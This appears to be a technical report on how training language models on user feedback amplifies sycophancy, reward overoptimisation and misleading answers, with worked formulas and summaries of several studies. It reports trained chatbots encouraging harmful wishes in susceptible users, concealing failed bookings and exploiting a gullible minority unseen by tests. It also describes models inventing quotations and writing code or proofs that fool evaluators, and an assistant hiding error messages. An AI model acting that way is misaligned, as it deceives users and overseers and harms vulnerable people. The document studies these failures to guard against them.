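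| Test | Before | After WildFeedback | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and some of them may be due to chance. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and code. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses in the logs, its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitation, and the follow-ups seem to have contained something useful. Since the method relies on the model to interpret the follow-ups, it should work better with models that interpret complaints accurately.

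Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method raises the hidden reward of the user who wrote the follow-up. In simulations, a model trained this way adapted to one user's taste for short, casual answers within about 50 exchanges, and adapted again when the user began to want the opposite. People want this from a personal assistant in matters of taste, but the method treats a preference about facts in the same way.

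### The dispute over whether feedback helps

Liu and colleagues doubt that follow-ups are very useful as training data. They had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had led to complaints twice, once using the original response and the complaint, and once using only the request. Given only the request, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of the pairs from LMSYS-Chat-1M. When the reward model was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%, so even then the feedback gave no advantage.

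They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B, on these answers. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. The scores below are for training on WildChat data.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
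| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones, badly in Mistral's case. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench already state clearly what they want. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow their actual instructions less closely. For example, it might give a vegan recipe to someone who asked only for a pasta recipe, because an earlier user wanted a vegan one.

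Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that user feedback does improve responses, but automated judges don't detect the improvement. They had models revise the same flawed response with and without the user's feedback. This is a fairer comparison than Liu and colleagues' first test, in which one answer started from a weak model's failed attempt and the other was written from scratch.

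In their first experiment, the researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model write four flawed versions of each, with one error per version, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. The model also wrote a short complaint in a user's style for each of the 2,000 flawed answers. Two models then revised the answers with and without this feedback. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger one, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 80.8%. Complaints that named the problem without the solution helped less, and just saying "wrong" helped even less.

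The second experiment used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. A model first removed feedback that reflected only one user's taste or circumstances, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept 47.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded whether each revision had dealt with the feedback. In a separate test, the same model chose the better of the two revisions based on the original request, without the feedback.

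| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |

The judge's choices look worst in cases where, according to the grader, only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. The judge picked the fixed answer in 34.0% of 215 such cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54.0% of 274 for Qwen3-8B.

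Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Revisions made without feedback more often improved style, which the judge may have favored. Models also seem to be poor judges of problems they cannot solve. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of the artificial errors, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time if Gemini had fixed that error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if Gemini had needed the feedback. An evaluation that relies on such a judge will therefore undervalue feedback most on the errors that are hardest to fix without it.

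The artificial errors support this argument well, because the researchers knew what was wrong. When people checked a sample of the grader's verdicts on them, kappa was 0.81. For the real conversations it was only 0.24. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the grader and the person each marked 80% of answers as fixed, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they actually agreed about 76% of the time. The kappa is itself uncertain because the sample had only 63 usable cases. The grader's accuracy matters most for the claim that the judge preferred unfixed answers, since the researchers used the grader to identify them. If the grader was often wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were correct choices. With the artificial errors, the judge was unreliable but did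 not favour unfixed answers. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed Gemini 3 Flash's error, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time and the unfixed one 39.0%.

The higher rate of fixed problems in real conversations is also partly a result of how fixes were measured. The grader judged whether a revision did what the user's follow-up requested, and only one of the two revisers had read the follow-up. A revision that gave in to an unfounded complaint could still count as a fix. The grader had instructions to look for new errors, but the human annotators said they could not be sure of catching these themselves.

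Both groups may be right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have good evidence that models can use feedback to repair an answer for the person who gave it. Liu and colleagues asked whether the repaired answers make good training examples for other people's requests, and they used complaints of every kind, including those that reflected one person's circumstances. Don-Yehiya and colleagues threw out more than half of the real feedback for this reason and did not train a model on the rest. Repeating Liu and colleagues' training with that filter, and having people judge the results, would do much to settle the question.

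### When the user's correction is wrong

In another version of the cold example, the assistant correctly tells the user that antibiotics will not help. She replies, "That's wrong, amoxicillin cured my last cold." The assistant apologises and agrees that amoxicillin is a good choice, and she thanks it. The log appears to show a failure, a correction and a satisfied user, just as it would if the first answer had been wrong.

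A rewriting method would store the second answer as better than the first. The token method does something similar with a single word. Suppose the model gave "not" a probability of 95% in "antibiotics will not help", and the probability falls to 40% given her objection. The score is ln(0.40/0.95), or −0.87, and training makes the true statement less likely for people who never disputed it. If the probability had stayed at 95%, the score would have been zero and nothing would have changed. The method is therefore safe only to the extent that the model keeps its correct answers when someone challenges them. Claude 1.3, which backed down on almost every question in Sharma and colleagues' tests, would have been very unsafe to train in this way.

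Users' corrections can harm a model even when most of them are right. Suppose 100 users object to an answer, 80 of them rightly. The assistant fixes 72 of the 80 bad answers and gives way to 15 of the 20 mistaken users. All 87 users are pleased, so the log records 87 successes, but about one in six of those successes trains the model on a false answer. The training data still improve on average. But mistaken objections cluster around popular misconceptions. For example, almost everyone who objects to being told that antibiotics don't cure colds will be wrong. The model could therefore get worse on such questions even as it improves overall.

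All of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' artificial complaints were justified, so their fix rates do not show how often a model would spoil a good answer after a mistaken complaint. They could measure this with their existing material by sending the same curt "Wrong." in reply to the original answers, without the added errors, and counting how many the model changes for the worse.

The existing safeguards catch only some mistaken corrections. Jin and colleagues' filter drops a rewrite that scores below the original, but a reward model that favours agreement may score the amoxicillin answer higher. The filter for personal taste is designed to keep feedback about factual errors, and a false correction looks like such feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles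 to the prompt containing the user's follow-up, so that the model can weigh what the user says, but they did not test this.

One experiment did ensure that the corrections were right. Jin and colleagues started from mathematics solutions in which people had already marked each step as correct or incorrect. Simulated users then pointed only to steps that contained a mistake, without saying how to fix them. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is encouraging evidence that models can learn from sound corrections, though real users' corrections may be wrong.

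A developer could apply the same principle to real conversations by checking each factual correction before training on it. The developer could run a test for code, or consult a medical reference for the question about colds. The revised answer is marked as preferred if the user is right, but if she is wrong, the developer can mark the original answer as preferred and train the model to favor it over the revision.

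## How training enlarges small errors in the signal

If 60% of users prefer the answer that recommends amoxicillin for a cold, a model trained on their votes can end up giving that answer far more than 60% of the time. This is because training shifts the model towards answers that earn a higher reward, rather than matching the share of votes each answer received. How far the model shifts depends on a setting that the developer chooses.

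### Reward and the cost of change

For a request x, the usual aim of training is to make this quantity as large as possible:

E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the fixed starting model (the π_ref of the KTO and DPO formulas). E_π[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses y that π writes to x. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence, so a small β lets π move further from π₀ to increase the reward.

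The model that maximises this quantity has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The solution π* multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any model π, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The objective is therefore highest at π*, though real training at best gets close to it.

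Suppose the starting model gives response A, which recommends amoxicillin, 20% of the time and response B the other 80%, so the odds of A are 1 to 4. The 60/40 vote gave A a score advantage of ln 1.5. Training then multiplies the odds of A by exp(ln 1.5/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of responses recommending amoxicillin | Divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
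| Before training | – | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 94% | 1.28 |

All the trained models in the table learned from the same votes, in which 60% of users chose the amoxicillin answer and 40% rejected it. At β = 0.1, the model gives this false answer to nearly everyone.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The amplification also makes training useful. If 60% of users prefer the clearer of two accurate recipes, a model trained with a low β gives almost everyone the clearer one.

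### The covariance rule

The formula also predicts what happens to any behaviour as the developer lowers β. Write t for 1/β, so that a higher t means stronger optimisation. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + t × r(y) − ln Z, and differentiating with respect to t gives:

d ln π(y) / dt = r(y) − E_π[r]

A response therefore becomes more likely as long as its reward is above the model's current average. Now let g(y) be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so that E_π[g] is how often the behaviour occurs. Adding up the changes over all responses gives:

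d E_π[g] / dt = E_π[g × (r − E_π[r])] = Cov_π(g, r)

Training changes the rate of the behaviour by the covariance between the behaviour and the reward across the model's own responses. If a share p of responses shows the behaviour, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without it.

In the antibiotics example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.41 at the start, so agreement rises by about 6.5 percentage points per unit of t. It rises fastest when the model agrees half the time and slows to 2.5 points per unit when the model agrees 94% of the time. If the starting model never agreed, p would be zero, and training on this reward could not make it start agreeing.

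The rule applies equally to behaviours that nobody judged, such as the farewells of Meta's chatbot.

### When agreement rises and when it falls

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this rule to requests in which the user holds a false belief. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. With gentle optimisation, the model comes to agree with the false belief more often if the average reward for the starting model's responses that agree is higher than for those that correct the user, and less often if it is lower.

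They also traced the gap in reward to people's choices. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correcting one. The gap can therefore be negative even when agreeing responses win most of the votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses recommend amoxicillin and beat the correction in 60% of votes. The other one in ten recommend leftover pills from the vet and win 1%. Agreeing responses win 54% of votes overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

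The result of strong optimisation depends more on the best responses of each kind than on the average, because the exponential favours very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, nine in ten corrections are curt and have a reward of 0, and the tenth is warm and thorough and has a reward of 5. The average correction has a reward of only 0.5, so under weak optimisation (β = 5) agreement rises slightly, from 20% to 20.7%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1) the model mostly gives warm, thorough corrections, and agreement falls to 4%. A few exceptionally charming false answers could instead make agreement rise. A developer who measures sycophancy after a short training run therefore cannot assume that a longer run will move it in the same direction.

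These results are proved for an ideal case with unlimited votes and perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each resulting request, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the requests. The model was given different instructions for the two sets, so part of the difference in scores may come from an encouraging style.

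They then had a different model write N responses to each request and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the requests where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This could help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own requests, since someone with a false belief may prefer a response that matches it. They did not test this, but it fits the finding that Chatbot Arena users prefer agreement with invalid moral claims more strongly than Community Alignment's raters do.

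### A penalty for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its other responses. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, m₁ is smaller than m₀ and the penalty is zero.

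With only responses A and B, the formula gives a penalty of 0.41, equal to A's advantage. The two rewards become equal, so the model still recommends amoxicillin 20% of the time, whatever β is. The penalty keeps training from making the model worse, but it doesn't correct the starting model's errors. The result is provably the closest model to what training would have produced without the penalty, among all models that agree no more than the starting one. When there are many responses, the penalty doesn't change the proportions among the agreeing responses or among the corrections, so users' preferences about clarity or tone still affect the model's choices within each group.

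Calculating λ separately for every request would take a lot of computation, so a developer would probably use a single value for all false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when picking the best of several responses.

Knowing when to apply it is harder, because the developer needs a program that recognises agreement and a way to tell that the user's belief is false. A response can endorse a belief by leaving out the evidence against it, which the program may miss, and training would favour whatever forms of agreement the program missed.

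### When the reward keeps rising and quality does not

Even a signal that is right on average can mislead if training optimises for it hard enough. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the learned reward keeps rising but what it was supposed to measure gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored its responses with the gold one.

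The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on climbing. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- d × (a − b × d) when the language model wrote n responses and the reward model picked the best
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the amount of data. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, picking the best of about six responses raises the gold score by 0.75, the best of 150 by 1, and the best of 22,000 by only 0.75. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

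Random noise in the reward model would slow the gains without reversing them, under fairly general conditions. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A small error in the reward is hard to spot before training. In a toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model writes a good response 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a poor one 2%. The reward ranks the good response above the mediocre one, so it looks sound on ordinary output, but an irrelevant feature gives the poor response the highest reward. If that reward is 0.1 higher than the good response's and β is 0.02, the model goes from writing about 25 good responses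 for every poor one to writing about 6 poor responses for every good one.

The gold model defined what counted as good in these experiments, so they leave out the error this report is mainly about. If users' votes had been the gold standard in the antibiotics example, a rise in agreement from 20% to 94% would have looked like pure improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may pick responses that only appear to match what they want, and that their curves do not capture this. When the antibiotics example is scored by whether the answer is true, the curve has no peak, because the model gets worse from the first step.

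### Later evidence on the curves

The same pattern also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such methods can overoptimise before finishing one pass through their data.

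This also happens when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its peak score of 31.2% on a separate, harder health test at about step 240. The score then declined while the training reward rose to 72%, and at step 600 the score was still below its peak. For a model trained on science questions, the score fell 22 points from its peak.

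Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional data helps. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The largest improvement each reward model could produce grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the divergence a developer allows should grow with ln M, since a reward model trained on few comparisons can't support much optimisation.

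The fit was very close, though ln M without the square root fit almost as well in several settings. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that an existing model had written. They did not test human preferences or train a language model on the reward.

Training on an imperfect reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. This error does no harm because the reward still ranks the responses correctly. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, who describe conditions under which quality improves steadily, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers.

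In one recent case, accuracy seems to have started falling immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model answered 50% of 84 test questions correctly after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its reward rose. By the end of training, its responses were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, its answers had changed from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four.

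### Training on simulated users

In these experiments, the weak point was a fixed reward model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the weak point is the user. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they updated the model with KTO and collected ratings of its new responses.

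They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip, with a booking tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
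| Advice on trying something risky | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, showed almost no harmful behaviour at first. It learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds, as did models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters.

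It was unrealistic to assume that every user in the therapy conversations would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made most users independent-minded. They gave a minority backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only this minority rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

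The formula for π* helps explain how so few users can have this effect. It applies to each request separately, and here the request included the user's background. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and displease 98%, and training would discourage it. Because the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can get good ratings from both. If it encouraged drug use with 90% of the susceptible users, harmful responses would appear in only 1.8% of all conversations.

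Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues and a widely used toxicity test. The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. Chatbots trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. A test can't detect what a chatbot has learned to do with susceptible users if it includes no one like them.

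### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers chose which users would reward harmful advice and wrote the prompts that made them do so. The experiment therefore cannot show how many real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues think such ratings are plausible for a minority of users, and they describe the set-up for risky advice as unrealistic. They did not experiment on real people, partly because it would be unethical to encourage drug use to collect ratings.

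The experiment supports the claim that if some users reward harmful responses, and their messages reveal who they are, ordinary training can produce a model that identifies and exploits them, even if no one intends it. The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the targeting still emerged when the backgrounds did not describe the users as gullible.

A model would probably learn to single out susceptible users more slowly from real ratings than it did in the simulation, where ratings were plentiful and susceptible users consistently rewarded the same behaviour. Real users seldom rate responses, and they do so for many different reasons. But a popular assistant has millions of users, so even 2% of them could produce many ratings. The closest real cases so far are Meta's needless farewells and the flattery of the GPT-4o update, which affected users generally. Neither Meta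 nor OpenAI reported that its model had singled out susceptible people, but an average over all users would not have revealed it.

### Other rewards

The developer can add a reward for something that users' votes don't measure. In the antibiotics example, suppose a fact-checking program adds c to response B's reward. A's advantage becomes 0.41 − c, and at β = 0.1 the result is very sensitive to c. The model still recommends amoxicillin 42% of the time if c is 0.3, but only 9% of the time if c is 0.5. Similarly, a slight weakening of OpenAI's primary reward signal could have had a large effect on GPT-4o.

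Williams and colleagues tried two remedies of this kind. Adding data from publicly available safety datasets, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy conversations. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. But in the booking conversations, instead of lying about bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter did not flag as harmful. Even where the filter worked well, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

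### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before the reward model becomes unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that training with such a penalty remained stable, while a method without one could overoptimise badly. The safe amount of divergence varied between models. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at a divergence that caused no immediate collapse in one smaller and one larger model.

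The logged divergence can also be misleading. When the legal model's accuracy had dropped to 33%, the logged divergence was about 0.007. A divergence that small, measured over whole responses, could change the rate of correct answers by at most about six percentage points. The logged figure may therefore be a per-token average, or the test may have sampled responses differently from the training.

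To know when to stop training, the developer needs a measure of quality that does not come from the same user choices. Scores on the health test peaked at step 240, but nothing in the training reward indicated this. Stopping early also can't correct a mistake in the votes, so in the antibiotics example it only limits how much worse the model gets.

### Fresh votes

Collecting new comparisons as the model changes keeps the reward model's training data similar to the responses it scores. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b × d × ln k. With b at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds would add about 1.4. They did not run this experiment, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds.

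New votes from the same people will reflect the same mistaken belief. Suppose a developer trains at the gentle setting of β = 1, collects new votes, and starts the next round from the resulting model. Each round multiplies the odds of recommending amoxicillin by 1.5, so the share of responses recommending it rises from 20% to 27%, then 36%, then 46%. After ten rounds it is 94%, the same as after a single round at β = 0.1. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in every round, and the harmful behaviours became more extreme as training went on.

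### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch errors that the reward does not penalise. Cursor tracked how often Composer made edits, which is how it noticed that the model was avoiding them. To catch targeting like that in the therapy conversations, a developer would have to compare the model's behaviour across groups of users, since the overall average would hardly change.

Williams and colleagues found that a language model reading the chatbot's conversations could recognise harmful responses about therapy and politics. It was much less reliable at recognising when the chatbot steered people away from a booking or left out the risks of an action. Such a check also needs conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has.

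## Answers that the chooser cannot check

A user who wants only the truth can still choose an answer that recommends amoxicillin for her cold, because she can't tell from the text of the two answers that the drug doesn't work against colds. Her choice rewards the answer that looks true to her, so training on such choices can increase a model's reward either by making its answers true more often or by making its false answers more convincing.

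Suppose she approves or rejects one answer at a time. If a share a of the answers is right, and she approves a share t of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then:

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

If half of a model's answers are right, and the chooser approves a share t = 80% of the right ones and f = 40% of the wrong ones, she approves 60% overall. Approval would rise to 70% if the model were right 75% of the time, or if its accuracy stayed the same but she approved 60% of its wrong answers. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by t − f points, or 0.4 in this example. The worse she is at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less the model is rewarded for being right, and if t equals f, greater accuracy does not raise approval at all.

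### Paying people to find the right answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on a reading task and a programming task. They had people judge the models' answers from before and after training, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had the passage but only three minutes, far too little time to read all of it carefully. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. Three to five other readers, with no time limit, had determined which answer was correct.

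In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). A correct verdict paid $9 if the student was fully confident and $4 if fairly confident. "Unsure" paid $2, and a confident mistake paid $1. A student with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, so the stated confidence levels mean little, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

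For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, one using a reward model based on earlier evaluators' judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Reading, reward from earlier evaluators | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
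|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong.

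Carelessness does not explain the result, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

### What changed in the answers

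Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about the funding of open-access journals, both chose the same wrong answer. The original model supported it with a loose general argument, while the trained model used made-up quotations full of figures. An evaluator wrote that the trained model's "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also contradicted itself less often, and self-contradiction is one of the easiest signs of a bad argument to spot.

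*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that choosers must check the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that developers skip this laborious step when they collect preferences.

In programming, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one case, the evaluator rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and approved the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

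Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity. They used a method that was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets this as a failure of the method to transfer from one kind of model to another. That may be the whole explanation, so the result does not show that the trained model had no internal sign of its mistakes.

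### The missing story

The most serious objection is that the model usually could not have known the answer during training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it truncated each story. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the truncated stories lacked the necessary information. The reward models had no access to the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

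Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the older model or its prompt must also have contributed to the original result.

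They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time cannot check long articles either. The comparison is only partly fair, because the reward model had no access to the passage, while a person with three minutes can at least search it for a quotation.

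The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on raters' judgments misleads people this badly, but it does not change the finding that people approved more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. Nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that their improved model got wrong were more convincing than before, since a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that user feedback has already had this effect in real products.

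The two experiments suggest that training against a judge that could see the story made the model's answers correct more often, whereas training against one that could not see it made them sound correct.

The original models were also small and old, but a stronger model later failed in a similar way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the whole question and the solution. Its approval kept rising while the model's accuracy declined, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A human mathematician might have accepted fewer of them.

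### When the chooser sees only part of the work

Users now don't see much of what an assistant does. For example, a user who rates an answer from ChatGPT has usually not read the web pages it draws on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what models learn when they are trained on feedback from people who see only part of the assistant's work.

Let s be everything the assistant did, G(s) its true value, and o the part that the person sees. She forms a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each s that could lie behind o, and she judges by the average value under that belief:

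G_obs(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

If she then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on her choices learns G_obs instead of G. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the assistant looks better to her because she overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the assistant gives up some true value and she underestimates it less.

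They proved that at least one of these must occur, relative to the best possible behaviour, whenever her feedback favours only behaviour that isn't truly best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees. "Deceptive" here refers to the effect on her beliefs, whether or not the assistant intends it.

In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then a package that needs it, while the user reads only a log. Suppose installing the driver earns 1 point and installing the package earns 10. A failed attempt at the package loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses 1 more. The package installs half the time.

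If the assistant hides a failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver. A user who thinks the two explanations are equally likely values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2. She values a visible failure at −4, so she rewards the assistant for hiding it.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a user who suspects a hidden failure half the time | Value to a user who suspects one 90% of the time |
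|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
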